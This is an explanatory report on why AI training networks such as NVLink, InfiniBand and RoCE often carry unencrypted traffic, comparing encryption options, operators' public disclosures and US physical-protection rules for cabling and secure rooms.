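# Why AI cluster operators leave training fabrics unencrypted

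## Training fabrics and the ways to encrypt them

A training fabric is the set of links over which the accelerators in an AI cluster exchange data while they train a model together. Accelerators are chips specialised for neural-network arithmetic, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and a large cluster has tens of thousands of them. The data includes the model's weights, the corrections that training makes to those weights, and the intermediate results of its calculations. Encryption in transit is routine on the public internet, but much of the traffic on training fabrics reportedly travels in plaintext. Operators and suppliers give five reasons for this: the data hall is physically secure, encryption reduces speed, some switches have to read the data to add it up, engineers need readable packets to find faults, and the hardware cannot encrypt the traffic. Judging these reasons requires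 knowing what the links are, what data they carry, and where along the path it could be encrypted.

### Why a training run needs a network

Memory and time both rule out training a large model on one chip. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. One hundred billion of them, at two bytes each, fill 200 gigabytes. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training needs four to ten times the size of the model in total, because the chips must also store gradients, intermediate results and the optimizer's records. A single accelerator has tens or at most hundreds of gigabytes. The paper also estimates, very roughly by its own account, that one GPU would need more than three years to train a model of only 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

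So engineers divide the work among many accelerators, which are connected in two ways. Scale-up links join the accelerators within one server or rack; Nvidia's NVLink is the best known. The back-end network joins the servers and racks to one another. According to *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), scale-up links typically span up to 10 metres with less than a microsecond of delay, while the back-end network typically spans 10 to 150 metres and runs at 400 gigabits per second or more. The two together make up the training fabric. A third network, the front end, brings in training data and takes out logs and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. It is not part of the training fabric, though Hoefler and colleagues note that some operators run the front end and back end over the same physical equipment.

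Most back-end networks rely on remote direct memory access, or RDMA, in which the network card reads or writes another machine's memory directly, without involving that machine's processor. In GPU clusters, the card can reach the accelerator's memory in the same way. In ordinary networking, the operating system handles each message and often copies it several times, which uses processor time and becomes a bottleneck at hundreds of gigabits per second. A web server encrypts in software, on data its processor is already handling. RDMA bypasses the processor, so at these speeds the practical places to encrypt are the network card, the switch ports, or the accelerator.

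Two technologies dominate RDMA in AI clusters. InfiniBand is a dedicated network with its own adapters, cables and switches. RoCE, or RDMA over Converged Ethernet, carries RDMA over Ethernet equipment, and its second version wraps each message in the ordinary internet protocols (UDP and IP) so that any router can forward it. RoCE uses InfiniBand's transport protocol largely unchanged, and that protocol is more than 25 years old. According to Hoefler and colleagues, network designers now have over a thousand times more computation available per bit moved than InfiniBand's designers had. They use this to argue for a new protocol, but it is also relevant to encryption, because a cipher adds computation for each bit.

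RoCE traffic is also easier to read than NVLink traffic. Avesani and colleagues point out that engineers can capture RoCE traffic with standard packet-inspection tools, whereas NVLink is proprietary and hard to inspect without special hardware. Leaving RoCE unencrypted is convenient for the people who run the cluster, but anyone else who gets access to the packets can read them just as easily.

### What one training step sends

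A training step runs a batch of text forward through the model to get predictions, works backward to find how each weight contributed to the error, and then adjusts the weights. The data that crosses the network depends on how the engineers have divided the model. Avesani and colleagues calculate the sizes of these transfers for a small model similar to GPT-2, with 128 million parameters and 12 layers, on eight GPUs. The same formulas apply to frontier models, which are thousands of times larger.

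The forward pass produces activations, the intermediate values that each layer passes to the next. Their size in bytes is B × T × d × s, where B is the number of text sequences in the batch, T is the number of tokens in each sequence, d is the number of values that represent one token, and s is the number of bytes per value. In the example, that is 32 × 1,024 × 768 × 2, or about 50 megabytes. Under pipeline parallelism, each accelerator stores a run of consecutive layers and sends its activations to the accelerator that stores the next run. Each boundary between accelerators carries about 50 megabytes of activations forward and another 50 megabytes of gradients back.

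Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several accelerators, which then combine their results through a collective operation, an exchange in which every accelerator in a group takes part. This is usually an all-reduce, which sums a vector across the group and gives every member the total. Tensor parallelism typically needs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. With the timings that Avesani and colleagues assume, that means a 50-megabyte all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. Few networks can sustain this between racks, so engineers usually confine tensor parallelism to scale-up links and run pipeline and data parallelism over the back-end network.

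Many recent models add expert traffic. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router assigns each token to one or a few of many sub-networks, called experts, on different accelerators. The token's activations travel to its experts' accelerators and back, so each mixture-of-experts layer requires two all-to-all exchanges in the forward pass and similar ones in the backward pass.

The backward pass computes gradients, which show how the error would change if each parameter changed. Under data parallelism, several copies of the model work on different text and must sum their gradients before each update to stay identical. Each parameter has one gradient value, so the payload is P × s, or 256 megabytes for the small example. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the payload is 350 gigabytes, though in practice many groups of accelerators share that load.

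A common way to run this all-reduce is to arrange the p accelerators in a ring and split the M-byte payload into p chunks. The chunks first travel around the ring, with each accelerator adding its own values as they pass. The finished sums then travel around again to reach every accelerator. Each accelerator sends 2 × (p − 1)/p × M bytes, or 448 megabytes for eight accelerators and a 256-megabyte payload. Each cable carries a single accelerator's raw gradients only in the first step, and partial or complete sums after that. Some switches can do the addition instead, which requires them to operate directly on the values.

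Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) and the closely related ZeRO-3 appear to produce the most sensitive traffic, because they send the model's weights over the network at every step. Plain data parallelism stores the whole model on every accelerator. FSDP and ZeRO-3 save memory by keeping only a slice of the parameters on each accelerator, and the group gathers the rest shortly before it needs them. In the simplest account, the accelerators gather parameters once before the forward pass and again before the backward pass, which raises total traffic to about one and a half times that of plain data parallelism. How much of a model an eavesdropper could rebuild from this traffic depends on which cables the eavesdropper can reach.

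Training traffic comes in bursts a few milliseconds long, at close to the full speed of the link, separated by quieter stretches of computation. Because the accelerators work in lockstep, one slow exchange can hold up the entire job. Avesani and colleagues found that, on a modest cluster with 10-gigabit links, the all-reduce took 15 per cent of each step with two GPUs and about 24 per cent with seven. They warn against applying those percentages to modern clusters, but the measurements show why operators are wary of anything that slows the fabric.

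### How authenticated encryption protects a packet

Modern network encryption hides a packet's contents and detects tampering in one operation. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses it to scramble the contents and to compute a short tag from the contents and any headers that need protection. The receiver recomputes the tag and discards the packet if the two tags differ, so nobody without the key can alter the data unnoticed. The tag can protect headers that stay readable, which is useful because switches need addresses to forward packets. The usual algorithm is AES-GCM, with a 16-byte tag on each packet.

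Key management for AES-GCM takes work because each packet needs a number that never repeats under the same key, and each key can safely encrypt only a limited number of packets. For the Ultra Ethernet protocol described below, Hoefler and colleagues put that limit between 2^27 and 2^34.5 packets, depending on the assumptions about the attacker. A 400-gigabit port that continuously sends 4,096-byte packets sends about 12 million a second, and would reach the lower limit in eleven seconds and the upper one in about half an hour. A person or program therefore has to issue keys, replace them while the job runs, and withdraw them from machines that leave.

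MACsec can also add the tag without encrypting the packet. Test data for the protocol, hosted by the IEEE, the engineers' standards body, include a packet with a 128-bit tag and readable contents. A link that "uses MACsec" therefore does not necessarily encrypt its traffic.

### Four places to put the cipher

Broadly, operators can use link encryption or end-to-end encryption. Link encryption protects data on each cable between neighbouring devices, so the data is plaintext inside every switch. End-to-end encryption protects data from the sending network card or accelerator to the receiving one, so the switches handle only ciphertext and some headers.

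MACsec is the standard form of link encryption for Ethernet. The devices at the two ends of a cable hold the keys, which they can agree on through the MACsec Key Agreement protocol, as the survey *Ultra-Low Latency (ULL) Networks* (2018) explains. With MACsec on every link, each switch on the route decrypts a packet and re-encrypts it. In a small example network from Hoefler and colleagues, this would happen three times to a packet sent between two machines in the same group. Because every switch has the plaintext, the operator must trust every device on the path, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* notes. That article promotes the chip-design firm Rambus, which sells designs for MACsec and its alternatives, but this point follows from how the protocol works.

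In AI infrastructure, MACsec is usually used on the long optical links between data centres. Encryption is easy to justify on these links. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, warns that training across several sites exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept traffic. Most of the argument over training fabrics, however, concerns cables inside a single building.

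IPsec encrypts traffic between hosts. The hosts or their network cards hold the keys, and the switches between them handle only ciphertext and the outer addresses. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* names IPsec as the protocol for protecting RoCE, but adds that it copes poorly with very large numbers of secure connections. In a training cluster, one machine may have many peers, and a network card that stores separate keys for each connection can run short of memory. Google's PSP protocol avoids much of that storage because the receiving card derives the key for each packet from a master key and information in the packet. As with IPsec, only the two ends have the keys and the plaintext. IETF's *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026), a draft for an internet standard, proposes a similar scheme and lists large computing clusters among its uses.

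The transport protocol can also encrypt traffic. In June 2025 the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group, published a successor to RoCE whose specification includes a security sublayer. *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.2* (2026) has a long chapter on the sublayer, and *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) followed in July 2026. Hoefler and colleagues, who wrote the specification, describe a design in which the operator groups network endpoints into a secure domain. A management service gives every member the same domain key, and in the more elaborate modes each member derives further keys from it. The members and the management service can therefore read the domain's traffic. Switches have no keys, but they can read the addresses they need for routing and, if the operator chooses, some of the transport headers, which helps with fault-finding.

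This design requires operators to trust a domain's members instead of the switches. Every key in a domain derives from one shared secret, so an attacker who extracted that secret from a single member and captured the domain's traffic could read all of it. Smaller domains limit the damage, and the design allows one domain per job. The sublayer is optional, so an operator can run Ultra Ethernet entirely in plaintext.

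Encryption described as "end-to-end" may not reach the accelerator. IPsec or PSP in the network card, and the Ultra Ethernet sublayer, protect data only as far as the card. The data then crosses the server's internal wiring to the accelerator as plaintext unless something else protects that stretch. Hoefler and colleagues say that their sublayer does not cover host memory, and refer to TDISP, a separate protocol, for connections inside the server.

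The last place to encrypt is the accelerator itself. The sending accelerator encrypts data before it leaves the chip, and the receiving accelerator decrypts it. The two accelerators hold the keys, so everything between them, including the host's processor and memory, handles only ciphertext. This matters especially for NVLink, because its traffic does not pass through a network card and the network protocols therefore do not cover it. Encryption between accelerators complements confidential computing, in which hardware isolates data during processing so that even the data centre's operator cannot read it. Readers would need to check product specifications to see which products can encrypt at full line rate, here or in the other places.

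### Why isolation does not hide data

Operators who leave a fabric in plaintext may still have isolated it. A physically separate back-end network has no connection to the office or the internet. A partitioned network also divides one fabric among several jobs or customers, so that a machine in one partition cannot send to a machine in another. According to SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks*, each endpoint in Ultra Ethernet belongs to a numbered job and can exchange data only with endpoints that have the same number. A job can also include encrypted domains, but they are optional.

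Isolation stops a rogue customer who sends packets through the network in the ordinary way. It does not stop someone who taps a fibre or takes control of a switch, because that person can read every packet that passes, whatever its job number. Encrypting each job's traffic with a separate key protects the contents in both cases, because a stray or stolen packet is unreadable without the key. Even with encryption, addresses, packet sizes and timing are still visible, and anyone who can cut a cable can stop the job. An operator who uses isolation alone therefore depends on controlling who can reach the cables, the switches and the machines that manage them.

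## What operators and suppliers say in public

Published documents only partly support the claim that training fabrics carry plaintext. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says it encrypts its back-end network. Nvidia, which supplies much of the equipment, says some of its products leave accelerator traffic in plaintext. Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta have published a good deal about their networks, but those publications don't establish whether their training fabrics carry plaintext. Most of what cloud companies say about encryption concerns a different kind of traffic.

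### Ordinary cloud traffic

Several companies encrypt traffic by default between web servers, databases and other rented machines on their ordinary cloud networks. Google Cloud (2025) says it encrypts traffic between virtual machines that use internal addresses. Each pair of host computers establishes a session key and replaces it periodically. Where the network card can handle the encryption, Google uses its PSP protocol, with a separate key for each connection.

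AWS encrypts traffic between machines in hardware on many machine types, but not all. In November 2025 it introduced controls that show customers which traffic is unencrypted and can block it. AWS's demonstration of these controls included one machine type that encrypts in hardware and another that does not.

Microsoft lets customers turn on encryption for virtual networks, with restrictions. For example, if the network has a gateway for a private line to the customer's premises, turning on encryption breaks that connection. Oracle customers can choose to encrypt traffic between a machine and its disk volumes, according to *Enable In-Transit Encryption* by the security company Trend Micro, which rates leaving this off as a high risk.

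These protections do not automatically extend to a training fabric. In *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs*, a conference talk from July 2026, Hasan and Inavolu point out that encryption in the host's normal networking software, such as TLS or the Linux kernel's IPsec, can miss RDMA traffic because RDMA often bypasses that software. A cloud company could truthfully say that it encrypts traffic between machines while the RDMA cards in those machines send plaintext.

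### Traffic between accelerators

AWS is the clearest counter-example to the claim that training fabrics are unencrypted. Its back-end network uses the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), a network device that bypasses the operating system much as RDMA does. In *Data protection*, a page of guidance on high-performance computing, AWS says that it automatically encrypts EFA traffic between cluster members. Its Nitro hardware performs the encryption, which is authenticated and uses 256-bit keys. AWS says that the encryption doesn't affect network performance, but the page gives no measurements.

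This applies only to the machine types listed in AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2*. They include Nvidia GPU machines from the P4d to the P6e-GB200, and the Trn1 and Trn2, which use AWS's own Trainium accelerators. The machines must be in the same region and in the same private network or linked ones, and their traffic must not pass through a device such as a load balancer. A training job in one data centre would normally meet these conditions.

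The AWS statements cover traffic between rented machines, and neither page mentions NVLink. They also do not specify who can obtain the keys. AWS says its staff cannot reach the encryption keys for the disks inside a machine, but it does not say the same about the network keys.

Google explicitly leaves two accelerator links out of its encryption document, NVLink and the ICI interconnect between its own TPU accelerators. Google Cloud describes both as separate from the networks the document covers, and does not say whether it encrypts them.

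It is harder to tell whether traffic on Google's RoCE network is encrypted. Google Cloud connects each A3 Ultra and A4 GPU machine to an isolated network through eight RDMA cards. It classes this network as a type of virtual private network, and its encryption document says that traffic between virtual machines on such networks is encrypted. The document does not list RoCE as an exception, so, read literally, it covers RoCE traffic too.

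However, Google Cloud's *RDMA network profiles* describes the features of these networks at length without mentioning encryption. RoCE networks lack many features of Google's ordinary networks, including VPN connections and packet mirroring, which copies traffic for inspection. Some RoCE networks also serve bare-metal machines, where the customer rents the whole physical computer, so a promise about virtual machines may not cover them. Google's documents therefore do not show whether it encrypts RoCE traffic.

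Microsoft connects many of its GPU machines with InfiniBand. Microsoft (2025) recommends its ND-series machines, which have built-in Nvidia networking, for this kind of work. It compares RDMA with ordinary IP traffic over InfiniBand on speed, latency, processor use and complexity, but not encryption. Oracle uses both RoCE and InfiniBand. Its detailed public account of how it keeps customers separate does not mention encrypting their data.

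*RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's RoCE network in detail. It reports that Meta physically separated the back-end network from the front end early on because it expected the two to develop independently, wanted to change routing more quickly, and wanted a suitable environment for delay-sensitive traffic. These are engineering reasons, so the separation is not evidence that Meta saw isolation as a substitute for encryption.

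In August 2026 Meta (2026) announced MetaRoCE, an RDMA protocol for AI clusters. The announcement describes how the protocol spreads packets across many paths, recovers lost packets and controls congestion, but does not mention encryption. Meta plans to publish the full specification in October 2026, which may cover encryption. MetaRoCE requires switches only to mark congestion and divide traffic among paths, so end-to-end encryption looks compatible with the design. Meta also wants single jobs to span buildings thousands of kilometres apart, and securing one data hall would not protect the whole route.

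Nvidia is the most direct about leaving traffic unencrypted. It offers a confidential-computing mode called Protected PCIe on servers with eight Hopper-generation GPUs (H100 or H200). The mode encrypts data that crosses PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPUs, but sends data over NVLink as plaintext. Nvidia explains that encrypting NVLink traffic on these GPUs would mean passing it through each chip's copy engine, a unit that moves data, and that this would add delay. Customers choose this mode for extra protection, so NVLink traffic on the same GPUs is presumably plaintext in ordinary operation too.

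VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs announced in January 2026, encrypts its entire NVLink fabric. The availability of this feature does not show how many operators use it.

Nvidia says that InfiniBand's access keys do not encrypt data, and its *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* contrasts them with cryptography that would secure every byte. Microsoft and Oracle use InfiniBand, so their InfiniBand traffic is probably plaintext unless they or their customers have added encryption. Neither company says whether such encryption is in place.

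In the table below, "confirmed" means a company says it encrypts the link, "denied" means it says it does not, and "undisclosed" means its documents don't make clear whether it does. The entry for Vera Rubin is based on a news report.

| Company | Link | What the documents establish | Encryption method | Date | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | EFA, between machines | AWS encrypts this traffic automatically on listed machine types | Authenticated encryption with 256-bit keys, in Nitro hardware | Undated | Confirmed |
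| AWS | NVLink | No statement | None stated | Undated | Undisclosed |
| Google Cloud | RoCE, between machines | Google encrypts traffic between virtual machines but does not mention RoCE | None stated for RoCE | April 2025 | Undisclosed |
| Google Cloud | ICI and NVLink | Google places both outside its encryption document | None stated | April 2025 | Undisclosed |
| Microsoft | InfiniBand, between machines | Microsoft describes speed and latency | None stated | April 2025 | Undisclosed |
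| Oracle | RoCE and InfiniBand, between machines | Oracle controls access and separates tenants | None stated | Undated | Undisclosed |
| Meta | RoCE and MetaRoCE, between machines | Meta has a separate back-end network and a new protocol | None stated | 2024 and August 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Nvidia | InfiniBand | The built-in keys control access and do not encrypt data | None built into the keys | Undated; related guidance from May 2025 | Denied |
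| Nvidia | NVLink on Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | GPUs exchange plaintext | None | Undated | Denied |
| Nvidia, per VentureBeat | NVLink on Vera Rubin NVL72 | The product can encrypt the whole NVLink fabric | Not specified | Announced January 2026 | Confirmed as a capability |

### What Nvidia asks of AI clouds

Nvidia also publishes requirements for companies that run AI clouds on its equipment. The 2026 security chapter, *Security and Identity Management*, requires "hard physical or logical isolation" of networks, data and computing. Operators must keep the systems that control the cloud separate from its tenants. They must also put the controllers that manage servers remotely on a restricted network, which staff can reach only through a hardened gateway.

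One item is a request for encryption and mutual authentication for all "east-west and north-south" traffic, meaning traffic between machines inside a data centre and traffic entering or leaving it. Taken literally, this would include the training fabric.

Nvidia probably does not mean this. The chapter names only mutual TLS "or equivalent" as a method. Mutual TLS is the encryption used by secure websites, with both ends proving their identity. It usually runs in software that RDMA bypasses, as Hasan and Inavolu explain. The chapter does not mention RDMA, InfiniBand or NVLink. Nvidia's InfiniBand keys would not meet the requirement because they do not encrypt anything. An operator could use separate encryption equipment or add encryption to the software that sends the data, but the chapter does not say that it must.

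Elsewhere in the chapter, Nvidia is more specific. It asks for MACsec on links from the operator's data centre to Nvidia's own network sites and object storage. It also requires operators to encrypt all stored data and to wipe GPU memory before a new tenant uses it. The chapter has no similar detail for the training fabric, which suggests that Nvidia wrote the general item on east-west traffic with ordinary networks in mind.

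### Keys and partitions on InfiniBand

In an InfiniBand network, a central program called the subnet manager discovers the devices, gives them addresses and sets the routes between them. It does this by sending management packets over the same network that carries the data, so a machine that could forge those packets might be able to reconfigure the network. Much of Nvidia's security guidance is meant to prevent this.

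The first protection is a management key, a 64-bit number that the subnet manager sets on each device. A device rejects changes to its settings unless the request includes the right key. Nvidia recommends replacing these keys with new random ones every 24 hours.

The keys have a deliberate weak point that lets a new subnet manager take over if the old one fails. When a device receives a wrong key, it reports this to the manager, and if the manager does not respond within a set period, the device stops enforcing the key. Nvidia recommends 60 seconds for the main key. Someone who could stop the manager from responding might therefore get past the key, which is one reason to block forged management packets at their source.

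Nvidia's network cards have a firewall in their firmware that can stop the host computer from sending or receiving management packets, even if an attacker controls the operating system. A further setting prevents the host from turning the firewall off.

Partitions separate the data traffic of different tenants. Every data packet has a 16-bit partition key in its header. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and one shows whether membership is full or limited. Full members can communicate with every member of the partition, but limited members only with full members. The receiving card, or the switch next to it, discards packets whose key does not match. Separate memory keys restrict which parts of a machine's memory another machine can read or write through RDMA.

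None of these mechanisms hides the data. In security guidance last updated in May 2025, Nvidia (2025) describes InfiniBand keys as access tokens that play no part in cryptographic operations. Even the partition key is readable in the packet.

Nvidia is less clear in another post, which introduces ready-made security settings for InfiniBand and says that partitions keep tenants "cryptographically and logically separated". The post describes the same partition keys and management keys as the guidance but no encryption of tenants' data, so "cryptographically" appears to be a mistake.

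### How Oracle isolates its tenants

Oracle rents out bare-metal machines and gives customers root access (full control of the operating system), so it has to assume that a customer may try to attack the network from inside. Oracle says a machine on its RoCE clusters cannot reach the back-end network until it has authenticated through 802.1X, a standard for admitting devices to a network. The switch then configures the machine's port for the cluster the customer has rented. The systems that control admission are on a separate network.

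InfiniBand does not use this kind of admission, so when Oracle added InfiniBand for machines with Nvidia's GB200 chips, it had to build similar protection from partitions and keys. Each customer cluster gets its own partition, in which all the customer's machines are full members. The machines are also limited members of a default partition, which lets them reach the subnet manager but not other customers' machines. Both the network card and the switch enforce these rules, and the card accepts only signed firmware, so a customer cannot install a version that ignores the rules.

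Partitions depend on the subnet manager recognising each card by its 64-bit identifier. Oracle found that a customer with root access can change this identifier, although Nvidia calls spoofing it nearly impossible. Nvidia's longer guidance also acknowledges the risk. If a customer copied the identifier of another customer's card, the subnet manager could disable both cards and cut off the other customer.

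At the factory, Oracle records the identifier of every card and switch. It combines these with the cluster's planned layout in a file that lists which device should be at the end of each cable. If a different identifier appears on a port, the subnet manager disables that port and leaves the genuine card alone.

Oracle also gives every switch and card its own management key and replaces the keys daily. It says most InfiniBand operators use one key for the whole network. Before handing a machine to a customer, Oracle turns on the firewall for management packets and locks the setting with a private key, to cover periods when the subnet manager is unavailable. It also limits how many requests each machine can send to the subnet manager, so a customer cannot overwhelm it.

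These are serious protections against a malicious customer who controls one or more machines. They depend on the switches, the cards' firmware and the subnet manager working as Oracle intends. Isolation alone does not stop cable taps or insiders who control a switch, and Oracle's account covers neither.

### Who gives the five reasons

Companies give some of the five reasons more openly than the other reasons for leaving fabrics unencrypted. Their pages are evidence that people use these arguments, but not that the arguments are correct.

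RDP, an Indian server manufacturer, makes the argument from physical security most plainly in *Network and Access Security for GPU Clusters* (2026). It considers unencrypted InfiniBand acceptable if the fabric is "physically confined to infrastructure you control" and partitioned between tenants, but a real security problem if the fabric spans several sites or trust domains without other protection.

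In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attack could expose data on NVLink. The reply confirmed that it could, but added that an attacker might struggle to obtain equipment to decode a proprietary protocol. This argument would apply even if the data hall were poorly guarded.

Nvidia cites speed as a reason not to encrypt. In its article on InfiniBand security, it says that securing every byte with cryptography "can impact speed". It also says that it allows plaintext on NVLink under Protected PCIe "to minimize performance impact".

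The argument about switches that compute on data has no such clear source among these companies. Nvidia describes SHARP, its system for in-network reduction, as "applying compute logic on the switch itself". It explains which keys protect SHARP's management messages, but does not give SHARP as a reason to leave the data unencrypted. It is easy to infer from how SHARP works that encryption conflicts with in-network reduction, but that does not show that any operator decided against encryption for this reason.

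The evidence for the fault-finding argument is also indirect. Semiconductor Engineering says that Ultra Ethernet's option to leave some transport headers readable is "for ease of inspection and debugging". That is a reason to expose some headers, but it does not require exposing the gradients, activations or weights in the rest of the packet.

RDP makes the hardware argument that "line-rate crypto at fabric speeds has historically been impractical". A reply in another Nvidia forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, supports a narrower version. It says that Hopper's Protected PCIe mode has no NVLink encryption, but that the newer Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware that encrypts at or near line rate. For Ethernet, though, Semiconductor Engineering says that MACsec and IPsec can already handle terabits per second. AWS also claims to encrypt EFA traffic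 without slowing it down, which counts against the hardware argument as a general rule.

### Limits of the public record

A company that does not mention encryption may still use it. For example, the introduction to AWS's *Elastic Fabric Adapter for AI/ML and HPC workloads on Amazon EC2* describes EFA's latency, throughput and scale but does not mention that AWS encrypts the traffic. Google, Microsoft, Oracle or Meta could likewise have protections that they describe elsewhere or keep confidential.

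General statements from suppliers do not show what share of AI clusters use encryption. RDP says that RDMA fabrics are generally unencrypted, while Semiconductor Engineering says that operators already use IPsec on some back-end networks. These claims can both be true, but neither is backed by a survey or names the operators.

The cloud documents also describe machines that customers rent. A company may configure the clusters where it trains its own models differently, and customers may encrypt data in their own software before it reaches the network. In both cases the documents would not reliably show whether the traffic on the cable is encrypted.

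Microsoft's InfiniBand documentation dates from April 2025 and may no longer describe its newest clusters. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Lambda and others among the cloud companies adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. It also reports Nvidia's claim that its software can provide end-to-end encryption at up to 800 gigabits per second. Adoption does not mean that these companies turn on encryption for every training job.

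An operator could show whether its own fabric is encrypted by publishing the encryption settings for each type of link, ideally with an outside audit. Hasan and Inavolu propose a system that reports to a cluster's scheduling software which machines can protect RDMA traffic with MACsec, so that a customer can ask for a job to run only on those machines. They have demonstrated it on a test system.

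## Rules and experience of physical protection

Operators can make a good case for relying on physical security. Someone normally has to be in the data hall to tap a cable in a training fabric. Anyone who can do that can also open the servers, where the accelerators ordinarily keep the same weights and gradients in plaintext while they compute. Encrypting the cable would protect the data for a few metres and leave it readable at both ends. The operator has to guard the hall anyway, because the equipment is expensive and unplugging it can stop a job, and if the guarding works, encryption seems to add little.

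This depends on the guarding covering everyone who can reach a cable or a switch, including the people the operator lets in, and on every cable staying inside the guarded space. Tapping a cable may also be easier to hide than opening a running server, so the two attacks aren't quite equivalent. Guards also can't stop someone who takes over a switch remotely. US government rules nevertheless accept unencrypted traffic under physical conditions that they define in detail.

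### Physical protection in place of encryption

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems that many companies also use. Its control SC-8 requires organisations to protect the confidentiality or integrity of the information they transmit, on both internal and external networks. They can do this by "physical or logical means", which are a protected distribution system or encryption, respectively. A protected distribution system is copper or fibre cabling with enough physical and electromagnetic protection to carry classified information unencrypted.

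Guarded cabling has an advantage over encryption if it keeps outsiders from reaching the signal, because it then also hides the addresses, packet sizes and timing that encryption usually leaves visible. NIST treats these as separate things to protect, and lists protected distribution systems as an alternative to cryptography for both headers and traffic patterns.

The choice narrows when an organisation must meet a baseline, a minimum set of controls for a given level of risk. In the catalogue, encryption and protected distribution systems are separate additions to SC-8. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists the encryption addition in NIST's moderate and high baselines. *System and Communications Protection (SC)*, from the US government's approval programme for cloud services, FedRAMP, includes encryption in all three of the baselines it lists and the protected distribution system in none.

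Tenable's *Cryptographic or Alternate Physical Protection* reproduces an older rule that required encryption unless an organisation had chosen alternative physical safeguards. NIST's current text for the same item has no such exception, although the basic control still allows physical protection.

FedRAMP's guidance has also allowed for physical protection. According to copies of that guidance on the compliance sites myctrl.tools and Cloudaware, a cloud company that chooses this option must keep the data inside either a controlled access area or a hardened or alarmed carrier, meaning a protective pipe or duct. A well-guarded data hall might therefore need no special pipework. FedRAMP no longer attaches any such guidance to SC-8 on its own page, so it is unclear whether an assessor would still accept this.

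FedRAMP's baselines apply to cloud companies that sell to the US government, so a private laboratory training its own model does not have to follow them. But they suggest that physical protection is no longer the government's usual choice for cloud systems, though it is still legitimate in principle.

### What guarded cabling requires

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) sets the rules for US systems that handle classified information. Its rules for guarded cabling are in CNSSI 7003, *Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015). They are still in use; a June 2026 checklist in STIG Viewer's *Protected Distribution System (PDS) Construction* (2026) cites them.

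A protected distribution system carries unencrypted data through areas that are less tightly controlled than the data requires. CNSS wrote the rules for places with a low or medium threat of espionage, and does not recommend such systems where the threat is high or critical. The threat ratings depend partly on location, so a data hall in the United States might get a low rating even if foreign intelligence services badly wanted its contents.

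In fairly well controlled areas, the installer can use armoured cable or ordinary pipe made of metal or heavy plastic. Less controlled areas need one of five stronger arrangements. The usual choice inside a building is a hardened carrier, which is steel tubing or ducting with every joint permanently sealed by a weld, epoxy or similar bond. The tubing normally stands at least 2.5 centimetres clear of walls and other pipes, so that an inspector can see all of it. The other options are to bury the carrier, suspend it between buildings, fit it with alarms, or keep it under constant observation.

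Data centres often run cables out of sight under a raised floor or above a ceiling, where they need alarms unless inspectors have an approved way to check them. The alarm must sound in an office staffed at all hours, and security forces must be able to respond within 15 minutes. The owner must also inspect or test the system on a schedule that depends on the data and the threat. Alarmed and constantly watched carriers are exempt from visual inspections.

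| Highest classification carried | Visual inspections per day (low / medium threat) | Technical inspections per year (low / medium threat) | Tests of alarmed carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | None / 1 | 1 / 1 | Monthly |
| Secret | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | Weekly |
| Top Secret or sensitive compartmented information | 2 / 4 | 1 / 4 | Daily |

In a technical inspection, trained staff check the carrier from every side, using mirrors if necessary, and open the access boxes. If they have the equipment, they also measure the line's electrical characteristics and compare them with readings taken at installation.

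CNSS says it emphasises detecting an intrusion over preventing one. That works well against a tap meant to stay in place for months, but it is less reassuring for a link as fast as those in a training fabric. At full speed, a 400-gigabit link carries 45 terabytes in 15 minutes, whereas the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model fill 0.2 terabytes. The 45 terabytes is an upper limit on the loss, because a single link carries only part of a job's traffic and the intruder would still have to record the data and get it out of the building.

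CNSS wants an organisation that finds signs of tampering to stop using the line, if practical, until someone has assessed it. In a training cluster, taking links out of service after a false alarm could hold up the whole job.

### What the room requires

Most of a training fabric would not need steel tubing under these rules, provided the room was secure enough. Top Secret data, for example, needs no protected distribution system in an area controlled to the Top Secret level. Such a system is for cable that runs between these areas, and both of its ends must be inside one. Whether a data hall would meet the rules therefore depends mostly on how secure the room is.

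CNSS defines a controlled access area as one under direct physical control, where people without authorisation cannot move freely and must be escorted or continuously watched by guards or electronic systems. A commercial hall with badge readers, escorts and full camera coverage might meet this definition. But the area must also meet the physical security requirements for the kind of data it holds, which are much stricter for the most sensitive data.

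ICD 705 is the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for sensitive compartmented information, a category of intelligence with especially tight access rules. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states, summarises the directive's requirements. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, including where pipes, ducts and power lines pass through, and the walls must block sound. Windows are forbidden except where safety codes require them, and those must stay shut and block radio and optical signals.

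Sensors must cover every entry point, and motion detectors must cover the space inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the material is locked in approved containers, or within five if it is accessible outside them. A running cluster cannot be locked in a safe, so the five-minute limit would presumably apply. The summary by Thiergart and colleagues also includes countermeasures against stray electronic signals, such as radio shielding, conditioned power supplies and a ban on wireless devices.

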